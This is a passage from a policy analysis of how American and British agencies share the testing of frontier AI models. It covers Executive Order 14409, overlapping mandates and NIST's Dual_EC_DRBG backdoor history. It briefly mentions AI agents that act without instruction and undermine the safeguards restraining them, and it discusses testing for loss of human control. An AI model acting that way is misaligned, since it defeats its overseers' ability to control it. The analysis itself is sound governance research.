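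Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which the tasks do not conflict but compete for the same hours. The standard treatment is *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. A "principal" is someone who wants work done, such as an employer or a minister, and an "agent" is the person or body that does it. In the simplest case, the agent divides its effort between two tasks and maximises

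a1·t1 + a2·t2 − C(t1 + t2)

Here t1 and t2 are the hours spent on each task, and a1 and a2 are the hourly rewards for each. C is the burden of working, which depends only on the total hours and rises faster as they increase.

Call the total T and hold it fixed for a moment. Since t2 is then T − t1, the agent's payoff becomes

a2·T + (a1 − a2)·t1 − C(T)

If a2 is smaller than a1, the bracket is positive, so the agent gains from every hour it moves from task 2 to task 1. It therefore spends all its time on task 1 and works until the cost of one more hour equals a1.

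Surprisingly, a principal who raises a2, the reward for task 2, from zero to just under a1 gets no extra work on that task.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if an employer cannot measure an important task well enough to reward it, strong rewards for an easily measured one may do more harm than good. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect what the tests leave out. In such cases, an employer could do better by paying a fixed salary or by giving the two tasks to different people.

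A government body's rewards are mostly praise from ministers, larger budgets and good publicity. In a hypothetical body, twelve evaluators can either assess newly released models or study how a future model might escape human control. Ministers notice each assessment, so each evaluator assigned to that work earns the body ten points of credit a year. The research takes a long time and may never produce a clear result, so each evaluator assigned to it earns the body seven.

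With all twelve people on assessments, the body earns 120 points, and it loses three points for each person it moves to research. If ministers take more interest in research and its value rises to nine points per person, all twelve stay on assessments. If it rises to eleven, all twelve move to research. The body would do only one of the two jobs even if ministers sincerely believed that both matter.

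Eric Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) applies this reasoning to American agencies, mainly in environmental law. He argues that an agency with several goals will tend to neglect those that are secondary or hard to measure, particularly when they interfere with its main work. For example, a forest agency can measure its timber sales much more easily than the health of the forest's wildlife. If people think of it mainly as a timber agency, wildlife is likely to suffer, even when the law mentions both.

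The American mandate has some of the features that worried Biber. An assessment of a Chinese model has a date and a set of scores, and it serves the task of tracking competition. It is much harder to show that a guideline prevented an accident. The Biden-era texts made safety the institute's main purpose, but after June 2025 the mandate no longer named safety as a goal. If Biber is right, the centre will mostly do work that its superiors can count and value, and little that is less visible. The British mandate is less exposed to conflicts over industry promotion, but it still combines quick tests for ministers with slow research.

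### Where the multitask model goes wrong

The result that one task gets no effort is too extreme to describe a real office. It depends on the assumption that an hour spent on a task always earns the same reward. In practice, the tenth assessment of the year probably impresses a minister less than the first did.

In the example, suppose the first person on assessments still earns ten points, and each further person earns 0.4 less than the one before. The eighth then earns 7.2, more than the seven available from research, but the ninth would earn 6.8. So the body puts eight people on assessments and four on research. Research is still the less favoured task, but this split looks much more like that of an ordinary organisation.

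Staff are also less interchangeable than they are in the model. A biologist cannot fill in for a network security expert, so a body that has hired biologists will probably do some biology even if ministers praise other work. Time spent on one task may also count towards another, since software that runs hacking tests on American AI models will run them on Chinese ones too.

The most serious difficulty for AI safety bodies is that many of their staff care about the work itself. Some are researchers who could earn far more at the companies whose models they test. If a researcher gets seven points of credit for work on loss of control and values the work itself at another four, she will prefer it to assessments worth ten, and will do it whenever her managers let her. Holmström and Milgrom partly recognised this. They assumed that people will do some work without any special reward, which is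 one reason a fixed salary can succeed.

But professional motivation protects only the tasks that staff value, and those may not be the ones in the mandate. This protection may also weaken if the head of a body keeps rejecting the research that people joined to do, because some of them will leave and their replacements may be happier with the new priorities.

Under the routines explanation, a body takes its conflicting goals in turn, as Allison expected, so it might neglect biology for a year and then drop everything else to work on it after a frightening incident. In the multitask model, the neglect lasts as long as the rewards stay the same. A body's record over several years should help distinguish the two explanations, but a single year's publications would not.

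The model also has only one principal, whereas the American centre has to satisfy the commerce secretary, the members of Congress who set its budget and, lately, the White House. Each may reward a different task, and the published mandate does not settle whose preferences count when they disagree.

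## Who else in government has a claim on the same work

The multitask model describes one body with several tasks, but governments also create overlapping mandates, where two or more agencies are told to do the same work or jobs that depend closely on one another. For example, the hacking ability of a new AI model matters to the agency that writes security standards, the agency that defends government networks and the agency that spies on foreign ones.

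### Four kinds of overlap

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) avoids the usual word for overlapping responsibilities, "redundancy", because it suggests that the agencies do exactly the same thing. Sometimes they nearly do, as when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce American competition law, although the department can seek criminal penalties and the commission mostly seeks orders about future conduct.

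In other cases, lawmakers divide a job among agencies. Fifteen federal agencies help keep American food safe. The Food and Drug Administration covers most foods, while the Department of Agriculture covers meat, poultry and processed eggs. Some jobs also require another agency's consent. A power line across federal land, for example, may need approval from several agencies, any of which can stop it.

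Sometimes no agency is responsible for a piece of work. Freeman and Rossi do not list this as a separate type, but some of their examples show how it happens. In the American water system, some agencies run the dams, another protects the fish and another looks after water quality, but none has to make sure that the system meets all its legal requirements.

These cases differ in what happens if an agency does nothing. If two agencies duplicate the work, the other one still does it. If they divide it, one part goes undone. If each needs the other's consent, the work stops. If no agency is responsible for the work, it gets done only if someone volunteers.

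### The case for testing twice

In a 1969 article, the political scientist Martin Landau disputed the view that duplicated work wastes money. He drew on a proof by the mathematician John von Neumann that a system can be much more reliable than any of its parts, as long as the parts back each other up. The defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk quotes the article at length in *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022).

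Suppose an evaluator misses a dangerous ability in one out of five dangerous models. If a second evaluator has the same error rate but its mistakes are independent of the first one's, both will miss the danger in 4 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). A third such evaluator cuts this to 0.8 per cent. Each evaluator adds the same amount to the cost but divides the failure rate by five.

The opposite happens in a chain of steps that must all succeed. Acquisition Talk calculates that a process of 100 steps, each 99 per cent reliable, succeeds only 36.6 per cent of the time. An AI evaluation is partly such a chain, because evaluators need the right version of the model, a good set-up, a sound test and a correct reading of the results.

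Landau also thought an organisation with no duplication cannot learn from its mistakes. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he wrote that if an organisation has only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected". A government with one testing body may not learn that it has passed a dangerous model until somebody misuses it. If two bodies test the model and disagree, the government knows straight away that at least one is wrong.

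The British and American bodies have agreed to share research and testing, and Transformer reports that the British body routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies overlook. If so, American models are safer because a second government tests them.

But that arithmetic holds only if the evaluators make their mistakes independently. Suppose that in a tenth of cases the developer supplies a version of the model in which no evaluator can find the danger. Two evaluators will both miss it in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 13.6 per cent of cases, and adding more evaluators cannot bring the figure below 10 per cent. Extra evaluators also raise more false alarms. If each one wrongly flags one safe model in ten, two working independently will together flag 19 per cent of safe models.

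The main argument against duplication is that it blurs responsibility. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* traces the conventional view to Herman Finer, who argued in 1941 that ministers can be responsible to the public only if there are clear lines of command. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who thinks that when two agencies are given the same job, the most common result is that one leaves it to the other.

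In the example, suppose each evaluator relies on the other to be careful, so its own failure rate rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Both will now miss the danger in 25 per cent of cases, so the government would have done better with a single careful evaluator, which would miss it in 20 per cent. The same is true whenever each evaluator's failure rate rises above about 45 per cent (the square root of 0.2).

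A government could satisfy both Landau and Finer by keeping two independent testers and making one official answerable for comparing their results and acting on them. On paper, the American government had something close to this in 2024.

### How the United States divided the testing

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided the work mainly by whether it was classified. The AI Safety Institute would lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", as well as risks to civil rights where appropriate.

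Other agencies would carry out classified tests. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, had 120 days to develop tests of AI models' hacking ability. The Department of Energy, which maintains the nuclear arsenal, took charge of nuclear and radiological risks. Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute had to draw up a joint plan for classified tests related to chemical and biological weapons.

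Tests of AI models' hacking ability were duplicated on purpose, because the NSA could use secret knowledge of real attacks while the institute could discuss its methods openly with companies and researchers. Testing for nuclear risks was kept entirely separate.

The memorandum also required any agency that tested AI models for safety to send the institute its results within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm the public, the institute was the main channel for telling the developer. At least once a year, the institute had to report to the president on its findings and on how good the testing methods were.

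Agencies could still run their own tests on models they wanted to buy, and the institute was not responsible for judging whether a model suited military or intelligence work. The public text contained no order for classified tests of autonomy, so the institute was the only body instructed to test for it.

In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to put the memorandum into practice. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute chaired it, and the first members were:

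- the Department of Defense, including its AI office and the NSA;
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories;
- Homeland Security, with its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks;
- the National Institutes of Health.

The taskforce's members would jointly develop tests, assess risks and run exercises in which experts try to make a model do harm. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies. The announcement gives the chair no power to direct the other members, so the taskforce seems to depend on their goodwill.

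The line between civilian and classified testing also blurred. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part through TRAINS. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which makes it less likely that every tester will miss a hidden danger.

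A taskforce like this makes results easier to compare, as Landau would have wanted, but it could also make the testers less independent. If ten agencies write a test together and all use it, they will all miss whatever it leaves out.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 left national security evaluations with NIST and recommended that the agency add AI to the standard procedures organisations follow after a security incident. Under the published instructions, the centre therefore remained the main government tester of frontier models until the following summer.

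### What the June 2026 order says

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Its third section covers frontier models and assigns officials different roles in each step. The table also includes the second section's clearinghouse, which is meant to find software flaws and help distribute fixes.

| Step | Who leads or decides | Whom they must consult |
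|---|---|---|
| Build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities | Treasury; the War Department, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through CISA | The White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; Commerce, through NIST |
| Make the determination on "covered frontier models" | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director; the science adviser; the director of CISA; others in the War Department as appropriate |
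| Design a voluntary framework for access to models | The same three departments as for the classified process | The same officials as for the classified process |
| Form the cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury | The National Cyber Director; the NSA; CISA |

A covered frontier model is one whose hacking abilities reach a threshold set through the classified process. Commerce has a role in designing that process, but the order does not list it among those the NSA director must consult when deciding which models are covered. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* says that the NSA must consult Commerce and other departments in defining these models, which is true only of designing the process. The order never mentions CAISI, although the centre was already testing models for hacking ability.

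The president may simply have wanted security officials and his own advisers to make the determination, rather than meaning to snub Commerce. Treasury is also missing from the list, even though it is one of the three departments in charge of the section. The order does not stop the NSA director from asking for the centre's opinion.

The order is less clear about what the director determines. The words "such a determination" follow an instruction to "determine the threshold", so on a narrow reading the director only sets the threshold. A later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether their model meets it, but does not specify who answers. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads the order as giving the director the final say, and calls the choice of an intelligence agency significant. The firm's reading is more natural, since a threshold is of little use unless someone applies it.

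Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days (an earlier draft said 90) before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. These partners could include companies that run critical infrastructure. The period ends when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

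The order also says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that companies can refuse to hand over a model but cannot refuse the label. His objection holds mainly for models that are already available, because the NSA would find it hard to measure an unreleased model without the developer's help.

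The section concerns only hacking. A model that could help someone design a dangerous biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not count as a covered frontier model.

The three lead departments must consult Commerce on the process but do not need its consent, so they can go ahead even if it objects. The three must produce the process and the framework together, and the order does not say what happens if they disagree, so in practice each may be able to delay the others.

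The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the order leaves unclear which organisations should do some of the technical work, including developing the benchmarks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets, and that Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in 2027. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finished the framework in August but had not released it as of September.

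The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects, much as Landau does, that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside has the technical expertise to catch its errors. The federation wants the standard checked by independent research centres that already work for the government, and wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

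CAISI could still test the same models for hacking ability and reach its own view, but the 2026 order does not require anyone to compare CAISI's results with the NSA's. The 2024 memorandum told agencies to send their findings to the institute. The 2026 order only has officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a disagreement between the NSA and CAISI might never become known.

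Finer would probably have preferred the 2026 order, since it names one official to make the determination. But that official leads an intelligence agency, and has less reason than the head of a standards agency to explain the decision in public.

Freeman and Rossi describe overlaps that Congress created, and they observe that a president has no easy way to undo a set of statutes that earlier Congresses passed. But presidents and commerce secretaries created most of these AI tasks, so a president could reorganise them much more easily.

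### How Britain divided it

British ministers divided the work by subject. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained how the newly renamed AI Security Institute would work with the rest of government. He told the institute to take "a leading role" in testing models from any source, whether or not the public can download them.

Other bodies contribute knowledge of particular dangers. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, works with the institute on scientific abilities with both civilian and military uses. The Home Office, which is responsible for policing, partners with the institute's criminal misuse team. The institute also draws on the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises the country on cyber security.

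The institute also has at least one shared programme. Kyle lists the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which brings together government bodies and universities, among the institute's partners. A former GCHQ official also became the institute's interim director. Such an appointment can bring expertise and contacts from an intelligence agency, but a secondment would create a stronger tie because the official would expect to return to the agency.

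The greatest potential for duplication is in cyber security. Kyle calls the National Cyber Security Centre the national technical authority on the subject, "including AI", but he also gives the institute a leading role in testing AI models. He does not say in the letter whose view would prevail if the two disagreed about a model. This may cause little trouble in practice, since the institute needs the centre's technical authority and has the access to models that the centre needs.

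Britain moved work on bias and discrimination to another part of the institute's host department, which has separate programmes on fairness and on how to check that AI systems work properly. The American statement of June 2025 dropped the subject from the centre's tasks and named nobody else to take it on.

### Which risks gained an owner

A risk has an owner if some agency holds written instructions to test for it or to deal with it. The American and British texts give this rough picture:

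| Risk | United States, October 2024 | United States, late 2026 | Britain, from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | The institute and the NSA | The NSA director for covered models; the centre also tests | The institute, with the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Chemical and biological weapons | The institute, with a joint plan for classified tests | The centre; outside section 3 of the June order | The institute, with Dstl |
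| Nuclear weapons | Energy | Outside section 3 of the June order | Not mentioned in Kyle's letter |
| Bias and discrimination | The institute, where appropriate | Not among the centre's tasks | The host department |
| Loss of human control | The institute, through tests of autonomy | No named tester; voluntary guidance from three agencies | The institute, with no named partner |

More government bodies have taken on work on hacking than on any other risk. This could be a sensible response to events. According to Breaking Defense, Anthropic's Mythos can find thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, so the danger was obvious by June 2026. But governments also had large organisations with experience of hacking long before they had AI safety bodies, and under the routines explanation, new work should go to whoever already does something similar. The two explanations fit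 the order about equally well.

No ministry was already responsible for machines that escape their operators' control. The American institute became responsible for that risk in 2024, but the June 2025 statement did not require CAISI to test American models for it. The subject came up again in a different form in the autumn of 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks largely on their own) act without instruction and undermine the rules or safeguards meant to restrain them.

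The centre worked with the NSA and CISA to write the practices, which cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For example, developers should notify the government of an incident and confirm that they have contained an agent before letting it resume work. NIST presented the document as progress on the AI Action Plan's recommendation about incidents.

Three American agencies have written advice about loss of control, but none has clear responsibility for testing models for it. The recommended practices cover what companies should do about incidents during training and testing. They do not instruct any agency to check beforehand whether a new model is likely to cause one.

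Three days after the June order, another presidential memorandum told national security agencies to make sure the AI systems they adopt are "steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. That makes each agency responsible for its own systems, but it does not cover models that companies run for the public or are still training.

In Britain, Kyle warned that future risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the government could not afford to ignore them. He named separate partners for crime, military science and cyber security, but none for these risks. The institute does its own research on them, so it is the only British government body with a claim on this work.

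Because the institute is the only government body responsible for research on loss of control, no other agency can veto that work or claim the credit for it, and Parliament knows whom to ask about it. But there is no second tester to catch mistakes, and no outside department is waiting for the results.

The lack of an outside department with a claim on loss-of-control work may matter. In earlier work that Freeman and Rossi cite, J.R. DeShazo and Freeman argue that agencies can lobby one another to take secondary duties seriously. The Home Office can complain if the institute neglects fraud, and the National Cyber Security Centre can complain if the institute neglects hacking. If the institute neglects loss of control, the complaint will have to come from its own staff, Parliament or people outside government.

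## How NIST and the NSA shared cryptographic standards

Since the 1970s, long before anyone asked it to test AI models, NIST has written encryption standards for the government's unclassified computers with advice from the NSA. The NSA, an intelligence agency, employs more cryptographers than anyone else in the world, and part of its job is to break encryption.

The fullest account of how this worked is *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), a panel of outsiders that advises NIST. The report includes separate assessments by seven experts, among them the cryptographers Ronald Rivest and Bart Preneel and the computer scientist Edward Felten.

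The trouble began with the first standard, the Data Encryption Standard of the 1970s. The NSA altered some of the cipher's internal tables without explaining why, and it pushed for a 56-bit key instead of the 64 bits first proposed. Academics later found that the new tables protected the cipher against an attack they had not known about. The shorter key weakened it. Each lost bit halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so losing eight cut that number by a factor of 256. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another of the seven experts, thought a short key had made the cipher easier to build into the hardware of the time, but Felten knew of no technical justification. Outsiders in the 1970s could not tell which of the two unexplained changes had strengthened the cipher.

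### The 1987 Act and the 1989 memorandum

In 1984 President Reagan issued a directive that put the director of the NSA in charge of the security of all American government information systems. An NSA official later wrote in a memo that the agency had "engineered" the directive. The privacy group EPIC obtained the memo through a freedom of information request and quotes it on its page *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

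The U.S. Congress's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) gave the job of writing security standards for sensitive but unclassified federal systems back to the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST later in 1988. The bureau would draw on the NSA's technical advice "where appropriate" and had to use the NSA's guidelines only as far as it judged them suitable. The commerce secretary could make the standards binding on federal agencies. Only the president could overrule the standards, and he had to tell Congress promptly if he did. But the Act also required the bureau to "coordinate closely" with the NSA and other agencies, and left the bureau and the NSA to settle what that meant.

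NIST and the NSA agreed how to share work on cryptographic standards in a memorandum of March 1989, which Schneier (1996) reprints in full in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. It created a working group of six officials, three from each agency, to review new security techniques before NIST disclosed them to the public. If the agencies still disagreed after 60 days, either could refer the matter to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and from there it could go to the president. Nobody could act on the matter until it was resolved. NIST also agreed to ask for the NSA's help on "all matters related to cryptographic algorithms", although the Computer Security Act of 1987 had let NIST decide when to ask.

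A freeze during disputes favours whichever side is content to have no standard. If NIST wanted to issue a strong new cipher and the NSA preferred that it didn't, delay helped the NSA. The memorandum therefore came close to requiring the NSA's consent, whereas the Act had required NIST only to consult it.

Raymond Kammer, the acting director who signed for NIST, defended the agreement in Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) as "a structure for discussions" when classified and civilian interests conflicted. But Socolar (1989) of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, told a House subcommittee in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* that the agreement seemed to give the NSA more than the consultative role Congress had intended. The agreement also gave a president a way to block a standard before the commerce secretary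 issued it, without Congress hearing about it.

NIST replied that the working group would review only proposed research projects and had no power to approve standards. Socolar answered that the NSA could still delay any project NIST wanted. But he conceded that the memorandum did not legally bind the commerce secretary, and that NIST might keep firm control in practice regardless of the wording.

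An early dispute concerned NIST's standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Companies wanted a method that could also exchange secret keys for encrypting messages, as the popular RSA algorithm could. NIST instead adopted an algorithm from the NSA that could only sign. In his assessment for VCAT, Lipner recalls that many people in the industry, himself included, suspected the purpose was to slow the spread of encryption. Preneel saw no benefit to users in limiting the algorithm to signatures. Most companies ignored the standard and used RSA.

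NIST later added signatures based on elliptic curves and recommended fifteen curves, all generated by the NSA. A published procedure turned each starting value into a curve, so the NSA could not simply pick the curve it wanted. But Felten points out that if the NSA secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million starting values until it found one that produced a breakable curve. Nobody has found such a weakness, and Preneel reports that most experts think there is none. NIST could have avoided this suspicion by choosing the starting values itself in public.

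### A random number generator with a hidden relation

The NSA's next major contribution did far more damage. Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, and computers make those keys with a random number generator. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys, however strong the encryption is.

The generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, relied on two published constants, P and Q. Its weakness is easiest to see with ordinary numbers, such as 7 for Q and 35 for P. At each step the generator holds a secret number, say 12. It multiplies 12 by Q and publishes the result, 84. It also multiplies 12 by P to get 420, which it keeps secret and uses to produce the next number. Someone who knows that P is five times Q can multiply 84 by five to get 420 without learning the 12, and can predict everything the generator produces from then on.

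With ordinary numbers, anyone can find the five by dividing 35 by 7. In the real generator, P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, a kind of equation whose solutions mathematicians can add together. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times, and nobody knows a practical way to undo this when the numbers are large. So P and Q can both be public while the number that links them remains secret. In symbols, if P = eQ and the generator's secret number is r, then

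rP = r(eQ) = e(rQ)

The generator's output reveals rQ, and anyone who knows the number e for which P = eQ can multiply rQ by e to get rP, the generator's next secret state. Someone who picks e first and calculates one point from the other therefore has a back door, whereas picking P and Q at random leaves e unknown to everyone.

The real generator publishes only one coordinate of rQ, with 16 bits cut off. An attacker has to try up to 65,536 values for the missing bits and check the results against the next piece of output, which takes a computer little work. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a web page by cryptographers who studied the affair, the attack needs just 32 bytes of output.

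### How it became a standard

In 2003, the NSA contributed the Dual_EC_DRBG generator to a draft standard by X9, a committee that writes standards for the financial industry. NIST also took part in X9, and in 2005 it began turning the draft into its own guideline, which it published in 2006 with Dual_EC_DRBG as one of four approved generators.

By then NIST had several warnings. In October 2004, according to Preneel's assessment for VCAT, NIST staff asked a contact at the security firm Cygnacom where the constants came from and were told that the NSA had said not to discuss it. In 2005 members of X9 realised that whoever chose the constants could have a back door. In early 2006 researchers showed that the output was slightly biased, which is a serious fault in a random number generator.

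NIST could have fixed the bias by discarding more bits of each output. The NSA said this was unnecessary, and NIST took its word for it. Discarding more bits would also have made the back door impractical to use, which Felten thinks may be why the NSA argued against it.

To deal with the back door, NIST let companies generate their own constants. But it also advised them to use the NSA's, and a product had to include the NSA's constants to get NIST's validation. NIST told the committee it had never heard of anyone seeking validation for different constants. It had kept the generator largely because the Defense Department already used it and because a back door seemed unlikely. Preneel found the first reason very weak, because two computers can exchange encrypted messages even if they use different random number generators.

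In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, made the problem public in a short conference talk. In their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they pointed out that the standard did not state where Q came from, and then set out the attack. That November, in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, Schneier (2007) advised readers not to use the generator under any circumstances. He argued that including it in the standard made no engineering sense because it was too slow for anyone to want. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw the generator.

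In March 2007, NIST quietly changed the algorithm. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* (2014) suggests that NIST had accidentally disabled the back door by adding an optional feature for consistency with its other generators, and that the NSA persuaded NIST to make a change that restored it. This is still a theory, and the page presents it as one.

In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One described a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. The passages Felten quotes do not name Dual_EC_DRBG, but cryptographers quickly concluded that it was the standard meant. Within days NIST advised against using the generator, and in April 2014 NIST removed it from its draft guideline. More than 50 validated products had included it, and some versions of a widely sold software library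 from the company RSA had used it by default.

The experts who advised VCAT disagreed about how much this proved. Felten thought a back door "highly likely" and Rivest was almost certain of one, while Lipner saw no clear sign that either agency had deliberately weakened the generator. Preneel judged NIST negligent but could not say whether it had been complicit. The experts had little chance to settle the matter, because nobody from the NSA came to their main meeting and NIST could not release its correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had reviewed it.

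Strong but circumstantial evidence suggests that the random number generator had a deliberate back door. The case that NIST failed is much stronger, because its own staff made it. For about eight years, a NIST guideline recommended the generator even though it fell short of the agency's declared aim of secure standards, and no law or minister had changed that aim. This is an example of drift, a lasting gap between a government body's outputs and its stated goals that no authorised change explains.

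### Why NIST gave way

NIST's legal duty to consult the NSA cannot alone explain the failure, because the same duty applied when NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, which Rivest calls perhaps the jewel of its collection. NIST picked that cipher through an open international competition in which cryptographers tried to break each other's entries, so it could hear the NSA's opinion without having to take it on trust.

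When NIST was considering Dual_EC_DRBG, nobody there was an expert on elliptic curves, and its few cryptographers were short of time, so they concentrated on the generators they had contributed. The NSA would not explain where the generator's constants came from, and secrecy rules gave it a respectable reason for refusing. A NIST employee told the experts that NIST had asked whether there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to approve anything that could have one. Unlike the first question, NIST could have answered the second without the NSA's help.

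Routine made the problem worse. X9 worked by compromise, and Felten notes that such committees often accept a proposal that one determined member wants and that seems harmless to the rest. NIST then copied much of X9's text into its own guideline without a fresh review. Two organisations had nominally checked the generator, but both had relied on the NSA, so their mistakes were not independent, as Landau's argument requires them to be.

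The memorandum's dispute procedure seems to have mattered less than GAO feared. The procedure was still in force in 2006, but the assessments attribute the failure to trust, limited expertise and poor record-keeping. They do not suggest that the NSA needed a formal veto. In 2010 the two agencies replaced the memorandum with a version that kept the joint review before disclosure but dropped the freeze on disputed matters.

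### What the advisers recommended

In July 2014 VCAT advised NIST to hire more cryptographers, keep better records and use open competitions where it could. The committee said NIST could still ask for the NSA's advice, but had to be able to assess it and "reject it when warranted". It also told NIST's managers to review the legal requirement to work with the NSA and to seek changes wherever that requirement hindered good standards. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reports that the vote was unanimous.

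Rivest suggested replacing what he called "just a handful" of cryptographers with a team of about forty. The American AI centre's entire 2026 budget would pay for roughly that many people.

The experts disagreed about what should happen when the agencies clash. Lipner wanted NIST to take disputes to the White House, where officials could weigh intelligence against trade and the country's reputation. Ellen Richey of Visa opposed any appeal to higher levels of government unless everyone involved shared NIST's purely technical mission. Her objection seems stronger for a small technical body, which is likely to have less influence in the White House than an intelligence agency.

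NIST had begun making changes before the report came out. It hired a specialist in elliptic curves, started drafting rules for its standards process, and began requiring each standard to acknowledge the NSA's contributions. It also published its briefings to the experts. NIST sent the committee a formal response the following February (NIST, 2015).

### How far the precedent applies to AI

As with encryption standards, a small group inside NIST works alongside the NSA, which has secret knowledge that NIST cannot match, this time about how real hackers operate. The NSA's formal position is now stronger. NIST had the final say on its encryption standards but failed to use it, whereas under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director decides which AI models count as covered.

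The largest difference is that the NSA had an obvious motive to want a weak encryption standard, which would let it read other people's messages, while an inaccurate AI evaluation gives it no comparable benefit. An agency might keep quiet about a flaw in a model so it could exploit it, but nobody has shown that the NSA or any other agency has tried to distort an AI test. The history of Dual_EC_DRBG is therefore poor evidence that anyone will sabotage AI evaluations.

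The case is better evidence about honest mistakes. Suppose the NSA sets a threshold for dangerous hacking ability too high because its analysts misjudged how fast models would improve. If the NSA keeps its reasons secret and the AI centre assumes the agency must know best, the error will remain, just as the suspect constants did.

Unlike NIST, which lacked specialists in elliptic curves, the American AI centre has specialists in its own field, but the people who know most about a new model usually work for the company that built it. That company, unlike the NSA, has an obvious interest in the test result. If evaluators accept the company's assurances because they cannot check them, it will be in much the same position as the NSA was in 2006.

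A bad AI evaluation should also do harm for less time than a bad encryption standard. NIST told the experts that a withdrawn encryption standard can remain in working systems for years. An AI evaluation loses most of its value when the next model comes out, although a faulty test method could last longer if evaluators reuse it on later models.

AI testing is harder for outsiders to check than Dual_EC_DRBG was. Shumow and Ferguson could find the flaw in that algorithm because NIST had published all of it, including the suspicious constants. The hacking threshold for AI models comes from a classified process, and outside researchers seldom have access to a model before its release. If that process contains a similar mistake, they will probably not be able to find it.

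## How testing and standard-setting routines shape results

NIST's staff were following a routine, not a minister's order, when they copied a suspect random number generator into the agency's guideline without a fresh review. A routine is a standing procedure that an organisation uses to handle a recurring task without making a new decision each time.

Routines differ from orders, habits and policies. An order is a superior's decision on a particular matter, such as which model to test this week. A habit belongs to one person. If an evaluator always starts with hacking tests, the habit is lost when she leaves, but a checklist that starts with them remains. A policy sets out what an organisation wants, such as a focus on "demonstrable risks", and staff still need routines to carry it out day to day.

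Orders can become routines. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick told the American centre to assess foreign AI systems, and a year later its staff had tests and earlier scores they could reuse whenever a new Chinese model appeared.

### From agreement to publication

The American procedure for testing a company's unreleased model begins with a voluntary agreement. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The memoranda gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, points out that such memoranda are not legally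 binding.

The centre later renegotiated both partnerships. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson called them "ongoing" under updated memoranda. CAISI said in May 2026 that the new terms reflected the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. Between the 2024 and 2026 announcements, its stated aims also changed from feedback on safety to "voluntary product improvements" and a clearer view of international competition in AI.

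Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in the same announcement. Microsoft described its agreement more broadly than the centre did. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* that the work would also help to reduce "large-scale public safety risks".

By default, the centre tests the unreleased models of companies that sign. No official has to decide to exclude a company that refuses.

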